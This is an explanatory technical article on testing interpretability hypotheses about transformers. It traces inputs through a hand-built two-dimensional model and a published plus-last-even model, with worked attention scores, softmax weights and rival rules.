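# Checking an account of a transformer by tracing one input from embedding to output

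## The forward pass and the claim to be checked

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or symbols) and gives every possible next token a score. Training produces the numbers inside it, called weights, but no account of the procedure they implement. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to produce such accounts by reverse-engineering networks. One way to check an account is to take a single input, write down what the account predicts at each stage of the computation, then run the model and compare the results with the predictions.

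The account under test is a hypothesis about which algorithm the model runs and which of its parts carries out each step. For example, someone might claim that a model answers "+" with the most recent even number in the sequence, and that one attention head finds this number by scoring it above everything else and then copies it forward. Outputs alone can confirm or refute the first claim, but they can't confirm the second, because the model could reach the same answers some other way. Checking the second claim requires comparing its predictions, step by step, with a trace, which is the record of every intermediate quantity the model computes on one input. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, traced a sequence like this through a trained model whose internal vectors have only two coordinates, and most of the symbols below are theirs.

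### One run, from tokens to logits

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with one stack of layers to process the source sentence and a second to generate the translation. GPT-style language models keep only the second stack, and the steps below follow that version.

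The model has a fixed vocabulary and stores a vector x for each token in it, the token embedding. In the original design these vectors had 512 coordinates. Attention, which comes next, has no built-in sense of order, so the model adds a second vector p that depends only on the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built p out of sine and cosine waves, tried learned vectors instead, and got nearly identical results. For the token at position i, counting from 0, the combined embedding is

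e_i = x_i + p_i

An attention head moves information from one position to another, and nothing else in the model does. It starts by multiplying each combined embedding by three matrices:

q_i = W_Q e_i

k_i = W_K e_i

v_i = W_V e_i

The query q_i is a list of numbers used only in dot products with keys. The dot product q_i · k_j is the attention score of position i for position j. It is handy to think of the query q_i as representing the information needed at position i, the key k_i as what other positions' queries are matched against, and the value v_i as the information passed on from position i.

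Next the head divides each score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of coordinates in a query or key (the head dimension). The result is the scaled score, s_ij. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because larger heads produce larger scores. If the coordinates of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. They suspected that very large scores push the softmax, the next step, into a range where training barely changes the weights. In a trace, "score" can mean the number before or after the division, and the two differ by a factor of √d_k.

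A causal mask then sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, so that no position can draw on tokens that come after it. The softmax turns the remaining scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i0) + … + exp(s_ii))

Each weight is the share that position i gives to position j, and the weights for one query sum to 1. The head output is the sum of the values in those proportions:

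a_i = α_i0 v_0 + … + α_ii v_i

The model adds this to what was already at the position:

z_i = e_i + a_i

A feed-forward network (FFN) then works on each position separately. It consists of two linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them, in the original design the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The model adds the FFN's result back too:

h_i = z_i + FFN(z_i)

The output head, finally, turns h_i into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits:

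logits_i = W h_i + b

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so a token's logit is the dot product of its row with h_i, plus that token's entry in the bias vector b. A second softmax, over the vocabulary rather than over positions, converts the logits into probabilities without changing their ranking, so the logits are enough to identify the most probable token.

All of this happens at every position, and each position produces its own prediction of the token that follows it. Only the last position's logits are needed to predict a new token. In a single-layer model, the last position uses the earlier ones only through their keys and values, which depend only on e, so z and h at the earlier positions don't affect that prediction and needn't be computed. In a deeper model, such as the 96-layer GPT-3, they do affect it, because the second layer takes the first layer's h as input.

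### The residual stream

The two additions, z = e + a and h = z + FFN(z), are residual connections, which Vaswani and colleagues adopted from earlier work on deep networks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the transformer around them. They describe each token position as having a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the stream is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

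This is a restatement of the same arithmetic and not a new model, but it is what makes a trace readable. In the one-layer case

h_i = x_i + p_i + a_i + FFN(z_i)

so one can ask of the final vector how much of it came from the token, from the position, from attention and from the FFN. The output head is linear as well, which means that the same split carries through to the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, write out this decomposition for a model with any number of layers and heads.

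Elhage and colleagues also noted that queries and keys determine where a head attends, while the value matrix determines what it moves from there. A hypothesis can be right about one and wrong about the other, so the two need separate checks. They also noted that the stream has no privileged axes. Rotating every vector in it, and rotating all the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So if the even digits in a trained model sit at the top of a plot, their position matters only relative to the matrices that read them. Finally, a vector added to the stream stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading something in and writing out its negative.

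The equations above leave out several features of full-sized models, including the use of many heads. A layer usually has more than one, and the original design had eight. Vaswani and colleagues concatenated the heads' results and multiplied them by an output matrix W_O. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own block of W_O and summing the products. The heads' contributions are therefore also additive, and a trace can list them one by one, provided that it lists each head's result after multiplication by its block of W_O, not the sum of values before it.

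Normalisation makes a result harder to split into parts. Ferrando and colleagues explain that current models rescale the stream's vector before passing it to each attention or feed-forward block. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift; Llama 2 and others use a variant that skips the subtraction. The amount of rescaling depends on the whole vector, so the split works only if one holds that amount fixed at its value in the run. The original transformer instead normalised after each addition, so its stream was never a plain running sum.

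Some of the newest models do not keep the residual stream as a plain sum of layer outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widens the stream into several parallel copies. Before each layer, learned coefficients blend the copies into one input. Afterwards, other coefficients mix the copies with one another and distribute the layer's output over them. Part of each coefficient depends on the input. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), each layer takes in a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights that come from a softmax over depth and differ from token to token. One can still trace either model, but the trace has to include the mixing coefficients, because "the layer added this vector to the stream" no longer fully describes what happened.

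### Weights, traces and interventions

Evidence for a hypothesis about a transformer comes in three kinds. An account of the weights covers all possible inputs, since the weights are the same for every one. A trace shows what the model computed on one input. An intervention involves changing something inside the model, rerunning it, and comparing the new output with the old.

Different kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because they can be summarised in the same sentence, such as "this head copies the last even number". Based on the weights, that sentence would be a claim about every sequence the model could receive. Based on a trace, it covers only one sequence, and strictly it means that the head put most of its attention on the last even number and added something that favours that number in the output. The trace alone doesn't show whether the output would have changed without the head.

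Reading the weights may be the strongest option for very small models. Elhage and colleagues did it for transformers with one layer of attention and no FFN. They multiplied the weight matrices together to get matrices whose entries give either how strongly one token attends to another or how much an attended token raises the logit of each possible next token. By their account, no algorithmic mystery remained, but the matrices were far too large for anyone to hold in their head. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each has about 2.5 billion entries.

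More recent work has gone down to single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short description of when a given weight matters, and gave credit only if the description held up on fresh text. In transformers with mostly zero weights, 12 to 31% of the weights passed. That is a real advance on nothing, and it also leaves most of the weights without a description. (Their test of whether a weight matters is to remove it and see whether the predictions change, so the evidence is partly of the interventional kind.)

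A trace takes much less computation. The method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) needs one forward pass to build a graph of which components contributed to a prediction, but the paper states that a component's contribution in that run can differ from its causal effect. The usual standard for measuring causal effect, described in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), is to force one internal quantity to a different value, hold the other causal factors constant, and measure how the output changes.

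The different kinds of evidence work best together, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used all of them in *Circuit Tracing*. They drew graphs of the computation on individual prompts, looked for connections that hold across prompts, and perturbed the model to test the graphs' predictions, which mostly held, with some deviations. The connections across prompts were harder to interpret than the single-prompt graphs, because many large weights link features that are never active together and so have no effect. A trace of one input avoids this problem, because connections between features that aren't active together contribute nothing to it.

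### A model small enough to check by hand

A trained transformer is a poor place to learn how to check a hypothesis, because nobody knows in advance what algorithm it runs. If the prediction and the trace disagree, either the hypothesis or the arithmetic may be wrong. Researchers have dealt with a similar problem by building transformers whose algorithm they know from the start. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short human-readable programs into transformer weights, so that researchers can compare an interpretability tool's explanation with the true one. One of their examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". They show its run on a short input as a series of panels, one per layer, with every change to the residual stream in red.

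In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set every weight of a transformer in code, without training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication, all 26 runs with the strongest agent reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 examples per task that the agent had not seen. Knowing how a model was built is still not enough to tell which inputs it handles correctly. Mehta and colleagues note that their results do not guarantee correct outputs on all inputs; their test for greatest common divisors, for instance, covered only three-digit numbers.

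The hand-built model below is far smaller than any of these. It has four tokens, two-dimensional vectors and one attention head, with no feed-forward layer, normalisation or bias. Its task is to output the most recent even digit after a "+".

| Token | Token vector x | Row of W |
|---|---|---|
| "4" | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) |
| "6" | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| "1" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "+" | (0, −4) | (0, 1) |

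The position vector for position j, counting from 0, is

p_j = (0, 0.5j)

and the three attention matrices, with each inner bracket a row, are

W_Q = [[0, 0], [0, −1.6√2]]

W_K = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

W_V = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]

The matrices multiply column vectors, as in q = W_Q e. The head dimension is 2, so the head divides its scores by √2; the √2 inside W_Q is there to cancel that division and keep the numbers round. The causal mask and the softmax work as described above. There is no W_O, so the head adds its weighted sum of values to the stream as it stands. With no FFN, h equals z, and with no bias the whole computation after attention comes down to

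z = e + a

logits = W z

That makes 28 numbers, not counting the position vectors, and 15 of them are zero. The zeros are deliberately placed so that queries and keys don't depend on the first coordinate of the stream and values don't depend on the second. Each axis therefore has a role chosen by hand, unlike in a trained model.

These weights are illustrative and were not trained, so tracing them gives evidence about this model and the method of checking, but not about what transformers learn from data. The main input is "4 6 1 +", with "4" at position 0 and "+" at position 3. The correct answer is 6.

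## What the hypothesis predicts, and which sequence to trace

Mahajne and Moldwin trained their model on a task they call plus-last-even. Each sequence is made up of "+" signs and numbers from 0 to 10, for 12 possible tokens. The only rule is that the token after a "+" is the most recent even number. A "+" appears with probability 0.3 and can follow any number, so after a number the model can do little more than learn how common each token is. There is a definite right answer only at a "+", so the hypothesis is mostly about what happens there.

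The model reads at most eight tokens. It has one layer with one attention head, and its vectors have two coordinates, so a flat plot can show them without loss. The feed-forward network has 32 hidden units. Mahajne and Moldwin trained the model for 20,000 steps on 2,000 sequences. On sequences outside the training set, the model broke the rule about 90% of the time at the start, close to the rate for guessing among 12 tokens, and almost never by the end.

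### All 96 token-position pairs

Twelve tokens and eight positions give 96 token-position combinations. In a one-layer model, the embedding, query, key and value for each combination don't depend on the rest of the sequence, so Mahajne and Moldwin could plot all 96 before tracing anything.

In the plot of embeddings, even numbers, odd numbers and "+" occupy separate areas, and the eight positions of each token form a kind of ladder. During training, the "+" separated from the numbers first, and the split between even and odd settled between steps 5,000 and 10,000.

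The queries of "+" form a tight group, with the keys of even numbers close by and the keys of odd numbers far away. Mahajne and Moldwin computed the attention scores for every "+" query and found that even numbers scored higher than odd ones, and later positions higher than earlier ones. These scores are not attention weights, which also depend on the other tokens in the sequence.

They also computed, for every point in the plane, which token the rest of the network would rank first if the residual stream had that value after attention. The points that lead to a given token form that token's output region. In the upper half of the plane, "+" is the most likely token and no number stands out. The lower half contains a region for each even number, where the model is almost certain of its answer. Every "+" embedding lies in the lower half before attention adds anything, so the token and its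 position are enough to narrow the answer to an even number, but not to pick the right one. The values lie in the same order across the plane as the even numbers' regions, as expected if adding a value pushes the sum toward the matching region.

From these plots and one trace, Mahajne and Moldwin arrived at an algorithm with six steps:

1. Encode each token and its position as a single point.
2. Detect the "+", whose query differs from the query of any number.
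3. Retrieve the last even number, whose key gets a high score from that query.
4. Produce a head output that is close to a copy of that number's value.
5. Add the head output to the embedding of "+", which moves the sum into the output region for that number.
6. Predict the number.

They analysed only one trained model, from the default random seed, and they note that comparing seeds would make the analysis more robust. The model has a single layer and a single head, and they expect deeper models to be harder to read as one push toward a region. Two dimensions would also be too few for much more complicated rules. They claim near-complete interpretability only for the embeddings and attention. The feed-forward network appears in the algorithm as part of the map from points to tokens, but they don't explain what its 32 units do.

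Because only one seed was used, a prediction should be phrased so that it can be checked in any network of this design, for example "the most recent even number has the highest score." "The sum lands in the lower half of the plane" describes one trained network, and another could solve the task just as well with its regions somewhere else.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Mahajne and Moldwin wrote the six steps as a summary of plots they had already examined. Testing the algorithm means working in the opposite order and deciding what would count against each step before seeing the results. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuitions built from individual examples, and encouraged researchers to use those intuitions as starting points for hypotheses that could fail. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a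 definition under which an explanation counts as valid mechanistic interpretability only if it yields testable predictions.

Mahajne and Moldwin traced the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +. Counting from 0, the final "+" is at position 7 and the most recent even number is the 6 at position 4. The six steps lead to five predictions for that "+".

| Quantity | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
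|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | The 6 at position 4 has the highest score | Another position scores higher, such as the 4 at position 3 or the 5 next to the "+" |
| Attention weights | Position 4 gets more than half of the weight | The weight is spread thinly, or most of it goes elsewhere |
| Head output | It lies closer to the value of the 6 than to any other value in the sequence | It lies closer to another value, or halfway between two |
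| Output region | The "+" embedding lies outside the region for 6, and adding the head output moves it inside | The sum lies outside the region, or the embedding was inside it already |
| Logits | 6 has the highest | Any other token has the highest |

The threshold of "more than half" is a choice, since Mahajne and Moldwin speak only of a high weight. Without a number, almost any lopsided set of weights could pass. A stricter tester might require 0.9. It is important to choose the threshold before seeing the weights, because afterwards it is very easy to decide that any result was high enough.

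The table also tests the hypothesis in fewer ways than it seems to. Once the sum lies in the region for 6, the token 6 has the highest logit by definition, so a mismatch between the region and the logits would be evidence of a mistake in the map, not evidence about the algorithm. Someone who has closely studied the plots by Mahajne and Moldwin also already knows whether the prediction about scores holds, because every query and key in the trace is among the 96 they plotted. The trace adds the mask, the softmax, the weighted sum and the addition to the stream.

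The list is a stricter test if it includes places where the effect should be absent. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then working out which later quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay much the same. This advice also applies to a trace. At the 9 and the 5, for instance, the sums should stay out of the even numbers' regions, and "+" should be the most likely next token. If the head also pushed those tokens toward the region for 6, every prediction in the table could still hold, but "detect the +" would be a poor description of what the model does.

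Some predictions could also come true by chance in a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from a study in which standard analysis of a brain scan found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They report that many interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, and they want researchers to test findings against explicit alternatives. Eight keys compete at the final "+", so a random ordering would put the 6 first one time in eight. Only three compete at the earlier "+", so a random ordering would match the prediction there one time in three. Mahajne and Moldwin saved 200 checkpoints during training, so it would take little work to test the same predictions on a very early one and see which pass.

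Studies of larger models have begun to fix their predictions in this way. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) looked for the layers that write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and the pass marks, froze both, and scored the causal tests on 2,253 new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and they report the misses. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied grammatical rules that a small language model learns and then loses during training. Of their registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable, mostly because a measurement had failed a validity check or an edit to the training data had done unrelated damage. The unscoreable category is useful for a trace too. If no even number comes before a "+", the rule makes no prediction, so the model's behavior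 there shouldn't count for or against the hypothesis.

### A sequence that could prove the hypothesis wrong

In the published trace, the final "+" attends to the 6, the head output is nearly a copy of the 6's value, the sum lands in the region for 6, and the earlier "+" correctly leads to 4. The hypothesis passes, but a different rule fits this sequence equally well: answer with the largest even number so far. At the earlier "+", the only even number is 4. At the final "+", the even numbers are 4, 4 and 6, and the 6 is both the most recent and the largest. A head that searched for the largest even number would therefore also satisfy every row of the table.

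Mahajne and Moldwin do not discuss this rival, but changing one token would be enough to test it. If a 2 replaces the 9, the most recent even number at the final "+" is 2, while the largest is still 6. In a one-layer model, the other seven tokens keep the same queries, keys and values, so the only new score for the final "+" is the one at position 5. If the hypothesis is right, that score is higher than the 6's, most of the weight moves one position to the right, and the answer becomes 2.

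It would be surprising if the rival turned out to be true of this model, though the reasons come from outside the trace.

Two results suggest that the model doesn't answer with the largest even number. First, a model that did so would fail whenever a smaller even number came after a larger one, so its error rate on new sequences could hardly fall to near zero. Second, in the analysis of all 96 pairs, keys at later positions score higher, which a search for the largest number would not require.

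The pattern isn't quite conclusive by itself. If a 6 outscored a 2 by more than any difference in position could make up, later 6s would still score above earlier 6s, but the head would keep choosing the largest number. We therefore need to check whether the later of two different even numbers always scores higher. With six even numbers and eight positions, there are 1,680 such comparisons, counting each position of the "+" separately. All the scores needed are in the full 96-by-96 matrix in Mahajne and Moldwin's supplementary figures.

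The same problem arises with ordinary language. One rule that Li and Sreedhar tracked is that a girl's name calls for "she". "He" was more common in their training text, so a model that defaulted to the more common pronoun would still complete "Tom cried because" correctly. Testing whether the model applies the rule requires an input like "Sue cried because", where the rule and the default give different pronouns. In one training run on web text, the model got 94% of the items like Sue's right by step 925 but almost none by the end. It still got the items like Tom's right, so anyone who tested only those would have concluded that it still applied the rule.

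*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to male doctors. If every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could represent either property, and more of the same data would not show which.

A sequence that separates two rules may not reveal that the model follows a third. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One accepts any string with equally many opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires proper nesting. To find out which rule each model had learned, they used strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but bad nesting. Most models fell into the two expected groups. A small group accepted any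 of these unfamiliar strings that began with an opening parenthesis, although they were as accurate as the other models on the familiar kind. The string ")(" doesn't distinguish this shortcut from the nesting rule, because both reject it. The string "())(" does, because it begins with an opening parenthesis but is badly nested.

So a list of rivals should include some crude ones. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) advises researchers to beware of a bias toward elegant algorithms, on the grounds that a model will probably settle for a simple heuristic if it predicts well enough. It also lists cherry-picked cases without any attempt at falsification as a red flag for auditors. For plus-last-even, the crude candidates include copying from a fixed distance. Here is what several rules predict at the final "+", before and after the change from 9 to 2:

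| Rule | 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + | 4 1 + 4 6 2 5 + |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent even number | 6 | 2 |
| Largest even number so far | 6 | 6 |
| Smallest even number so far | 4 | 2 |
| Token two places before the "+" | 9 | 2 |
| Token three places before the "+" | 6 | 6 |

Tracing only the new sequence is no better than tracing only the original. The new sequence separates "most recent" from "largest", but unlike the original, it doesn't separate "most recent" from "smallest" or from "two places before". If both are traced, "most recent" is the only rule that fits.

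A carefully designed test can separate several rival hypotheses at once. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) does this for the way language models look things up in a list. The model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. The paper uses activation patching, which replaces an internal quantity in one run with its value from a run on another input. In the other input, Ann came second in the list and loved pie, and the question was about her. If the model looks up the answer by position, the patched run should give jam, the second item in the original list. If it looks up the answer by name, the patched run should give ale. If the patched value already points to the answer itself, the result should be pie, and if the patch has no effect, the answer should stay tea.

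Earlier work had supported lookup by position, with the strongest evidence from lists of two or three entries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 and found a weakness that the shorter lists had not revealed. In a small Gemma model, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior in the middle, where much of the behavior depended on the other two mechanisms.

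### The same choice in the hand-built model

The main input for the hand-built model, "4 6 1 +", has the same weakness as the published sequence. The 6 is both the most recent even digit and the largest, so no result on this input can distinguish the two rules. Swapping the first two tokens gives "6 4 1 +", where the most recent even digit is 4 and the largest is 6. The model answers 4 with probability 0.9935, which refutes "largest even digit" for this model.

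This happens because the token vectors of "4" and "6" have the same second coordinate, the only one that affects keys. So the digits' positions determine which one scores higher, regardless of which is larger.

The swap doesn't rule out the shortcut of copying the digit two places before the "+", because the correct digit is there in both inputs. The input "6 1 4 +" does rule it out, since copying from two places back would give 1 and the model answers 4 with probability 0.998. But that input alone wouldn't have been enough, because its correct digit is directly before the "+", so copying from one place back would also give 4. For any single "+", some rule that copies from a fixed distance will always fit. Ruling out all such rules takes at least two cases with the answer at different distances, and how many more are needed depends on which other explanations are still plausible.

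## Embeddings and attention scores, before and after the softmax

Two of the five predictions about the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + concern attention at the final "+". The 6 should have the highest score, and its position should get more than half of the weight. Checking these predictions requires tracing the sequence through embeddings, queries, keys, scores and the softmax. The hand-built model performs the same steps with numbers small enough to work out on paper.

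### From tokens to queries and keys

For each token, the model looks up a token vector, adds the vector for its position, and multiplies the sum by W_Q and W_K. On the input "4 6 1 +", the results are:

| Position | Token | Token vector x | Position vector p | Embedding e | Query q | Key k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "4" | (−1, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 2) | (0, −4.53) | (0, 2) |
| 1 | "6" | (1, 2) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 2.5) | (0, −5.66) | (0, 2.5) |
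| 2 | "1" | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −2.26) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | "+" | (0, −4) | (0, 1.5) | (0, −2.5) | (0, 5.66) | (0, −2.5) |

The first coordinate of every query and key is 0, as intended, so the scores don't depend on whether an even digit is a "4" or a "6".

It is easy to number the positions from 1 by mistake, and the output wouldn't reveal the error because it would still be 6. Every embedding would be 0.5 too high, and the "+" would give the "6" a weight of 0.826 instead of 0.879.

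In the trained model, the same steps turn the published sequence into eight of the 96 possible points. Mahajne and Moldwin plot these eight over all 96 in light grey, and do the same for the queries and keys. The two 4s are separate points because they are at different positions, 0 and 3, and the two "+" signs are separate for the same reason. These plots are a good check that the trace started from the right input, but they add no new evidence for the hypothesis.

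### Scores and the mask

The head now takes the dot product of each query with each key and divides it by √2. The query of the "+" is (0, 5.66) and the key of the "6" is (0, 2.5), so their dot product is 14.14 and their scaled score is 10. Here are all the scaled scores before the mask, with a row for each query and a column for each key:

| Query | "4" | "6" | "1" | "+" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | −6.4 | −8 | −3.2 | 8 |
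| "6" | −8 | −10 | −4 | 10 |
| "1" | −3.2 | −4 | −1.6 | 4 |
| "+" | 8 | 10 | 4 | −10 |

The "+" has its highest score, 10, with the "6", as the hypothesis predicts. The "6" also has its highest score, 10, with the "+", which comes two positions later. The mask removes that score and the −4 for the "1", so the "6" can't attend to the "+" despite the high score in this table. Only the −8 for the "4" and the −10 for the "6" itself remain.

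An unmasked score matrix can thus contain large numbers that never affect any output. Mahajne and Moldwin found this in the trained model too, where a "+" at position 5 had its highest dot products with even numbers at position 7, which it can never attend to. They greyed out every key from position 5 onward.

The plots for the traced sequence have one panel per query. The background colour at each point shows the query's dot product with a key at that point. The sequence's actual keys are plotted on top, with the masked ones in grey. Because the dot product is linear in the key, points with equal scores form straight lines at right angles to the query, and the score rises in the query's direction. The highest-scoring unmasked key is therefore the one furthest in that direction.

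That key belongs to the 4 at position 0 for the "+" at position 2, and to the 6 at position 4 for the final "+". In the masked score matrix, too, the largest entry in each "+" row is in the column of the most recent even number, so the first prediction holds.

### From scores to weights

In the hand-built model, the softmax turns the scores that survive the mask into these weights:

| Query | "4" | "6" | "1" | "+" |
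|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 1.000 | masked | masked | masked |
| "6" | 0.881 | 0.119 | masked | masked |
| "1" | 0.156 | 0.070 | 0.774 | masked |
| "+" | 0.119 | 0.879 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

In the column for "4", a score of −8 becomes a weight of 0.881 in the row for the "6", and a score of +8 becomes a weight of 0.119 in the row for the "+". One therefore can't infer a weight from the size or sign of its score without knowing the other scores in the row.

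The reason is that the softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row. Adding c to every score multiplies every exponential by e^c, and the factor cancels when the softmax divides by the total. Only differences are left:

α_ij / α_ik = exp(s_ij − s_ik)

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that differences in scores fully determine attention. For the "+", the "6" scores 2 higher than the "4", so its weight should be e², or about 7.4, times as large, and the weights of 0.879 and 0.119 match that ratio. For the "6", the "4" also leads by 2, so the ratio is the same, although both scores are negative.

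Some models add bias vectors to their queries and keys. Adding the same vector to every key changes all the scores in a row by the same amount, the dot product of the query with that vector, so the softmax gives the same weights. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that a key bias therefore has no effect on attention, as *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) had already concluded. A query bias does have an effect, because its dot product with the keys differs from key to key.

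Multiplying all the scores by the same factor changes the weights, unlike adding the same number to each score. A factor above 1 widens every gap and concentrates attention, so it matters whether a display shows scores before or after scaling. Mahajne and Moldwin's score matrix shows dot products before the division by √2, but the weights are computed after it. A gap of 2 in that matrix shrinks to 1.41, so the ratio of the two weights is 4.1 to 1, not 7.4 to 1. A reader who forgot the division in the hand-built model would wrongly calculate a weight of 0.944 for the "6".

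The second prediction, that the 6 gets more than half of the weight, is stricter than the first. The final "+" has eight available keys, counting its own. If the highest score exceeds each of the other seven by the same scaled gap g, its key gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 7e^−g), which is more than half only when g is above 1.95. With a smaller gap, the 6 could have the highest score and still get less than half of the weight. In the published weight matrix, each "+" clearly attends to the most recent even number, so this prediction holds too.

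### What the weights hide

In the last row of the table, the "1" and the "+" have weights of 0.002 and 0.000. These look almost the same, but their scores differ by 14, so the first weight is about 1.2 million times the second before rounding. Rounding also hides differences between weights close to 1. With only two keys, the larger weight rounds to 1.000 whenever the scores differ by more than about 7.6. Score differences of 8 and 80 then give the same rounded weights, although a change to the input that lowers the higher score by 10 would reverse the order in the first case but not the second. Judging how secure a result is therefore requires the scores.

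Some weights are high only because the token has nothing else to attend to. The "4" comes first, so its weight on itself is 1 even though the score is −6.4. The first row of any causal weight matrix is a 1 followed by zeros, whatever the model has learned.

Totals down a column are misleading for a related reason. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that keys compete for a query's attention within a row, but that nothing makes queries compete for a key. A row must sum to 1 and a column can have any sum. Here the column for "4" adds up to 2.16 and the column for "6" to 1.07. By that measure the "4" is twice as important, even though the only position that matters for the answer prefers the "6" by more than seven to one. (A high weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output, which depends on the values.)

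### Dot products are not distances

The head computes dot products between queries and keys, not distances, so points that are close together in Mahajne and Moldwin's scatter plot of queries and keys don't necessarily have high attention scores.

In the hand-built model, the query of the "+" is (0, 5.66). The key (0, 2.5) is 3.16 away from it and has a scaled score of 10. The key (0, 10) is further away, at 4.34, but has a scaled score of 40. A dot product depends on the lengths of both vectors and the angle between them, so a long key that points in the query's direction can score higher than a short key that is closer to the query. Distance and score would rank the keys in the same order if all the keys had the same length.

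There is a deeper problem with reading distances, which is that the layout of the plot is partly arbitrary. Suppose someone divided every query in the hand-built model by 4 and multiplied every key by 4. Each dot product would stay the same, and so would every score, weight and output. But the plot would change:

| Key | Distance from the query of "+" | Distance after rescaling | Scaled score in both cases |
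|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 3.16 | 8.59 | 10 |
| "4" | 3.66 | 6.59 | 8 |
| "1" | 4.66 | 2.59 | 4 |

Both plots accurately show the same model, but the "6" is the digit closest to the "+" in the first and the furthest from it in the second.

Rescaling is only the simplest case. Morrow proves that for any invertible matrix S, one can replace W_Q with S W_Q and W_K with the inverse transpose of S times W_K, and no score changes. The proof takes one line:

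(S q) · (S^−T k) = qᵀ Sᵀ S^−T k = q · k

The angle between a query and a key can also change without changing their score. With S = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the query of the "+" moves from (0, 5.66) to (5.66, 5.66), while the keys, whose first coordinate is 0, stay where they are. The query used to point in the same direction as the key of the "6" and now points 45 degrees away from it, but the score is still 10. Morrow calculates that if queries and keys have D coordinates, D² of the degrees of freedom in the query and key matrices affect no score. In a head of the size that Mahajne and Moldwin trained, that is 4 out of 8.

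Other measurements can also depend on this arbitrary choice. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled the queries and keys of trained models in opposite directions, head by head, and checked that the predictions stayed the same. Some engineers decide which heads to delete from a model by ranking them using the gradients of their weights, the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights. The rescaling changed these rankings. In one case, two versions of a model that made the same predictions had different heads deleted, after which one had 95% accuracy and the other 51%.

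Scatter plots of queries and keys can still be useful. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots the queries and keys of large models together after two adjustments that leave the attention weights unchanged. It first shifts all the keys by the same amount so that the two clouds have the same centre, then rescales queries and keys in opposite directions by whatever factor makes closeness track the dot product best. On one set of English sentences, the average correlation between distance and dot product was −0.94 for the language model BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that closer keys always score higher. Distance in such a plot is therefore a reasonable first guess at the dot product, but it is less reliable in some models than in others, and the dot products themselves are available anyway.

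This matters little for the published trace, because Mahajne and Moldwin computed the dot products as well as plotting the points, and the coloured panels show the scores directly. If someone redrew those panels after a change of basis, the keys would move but each would keep its colour. The even numbers' keys would no longer appear gathered near the "+" queries.

### Rotary position encoding

Many large language models add no position vector to the embedding. They use rotary position encoding, in which the head groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R_i is the rotation for position i, the dot product becomes

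(R_i q_i) · (R_j k_j) = q_i · (R_{j−i} k_j)

so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. A trace of such a model has to record queries and keys after the rotation. In the first layer, two 4s at different positions have exactly the same embedding, and the plots of unrotated keys would put them at the same point.

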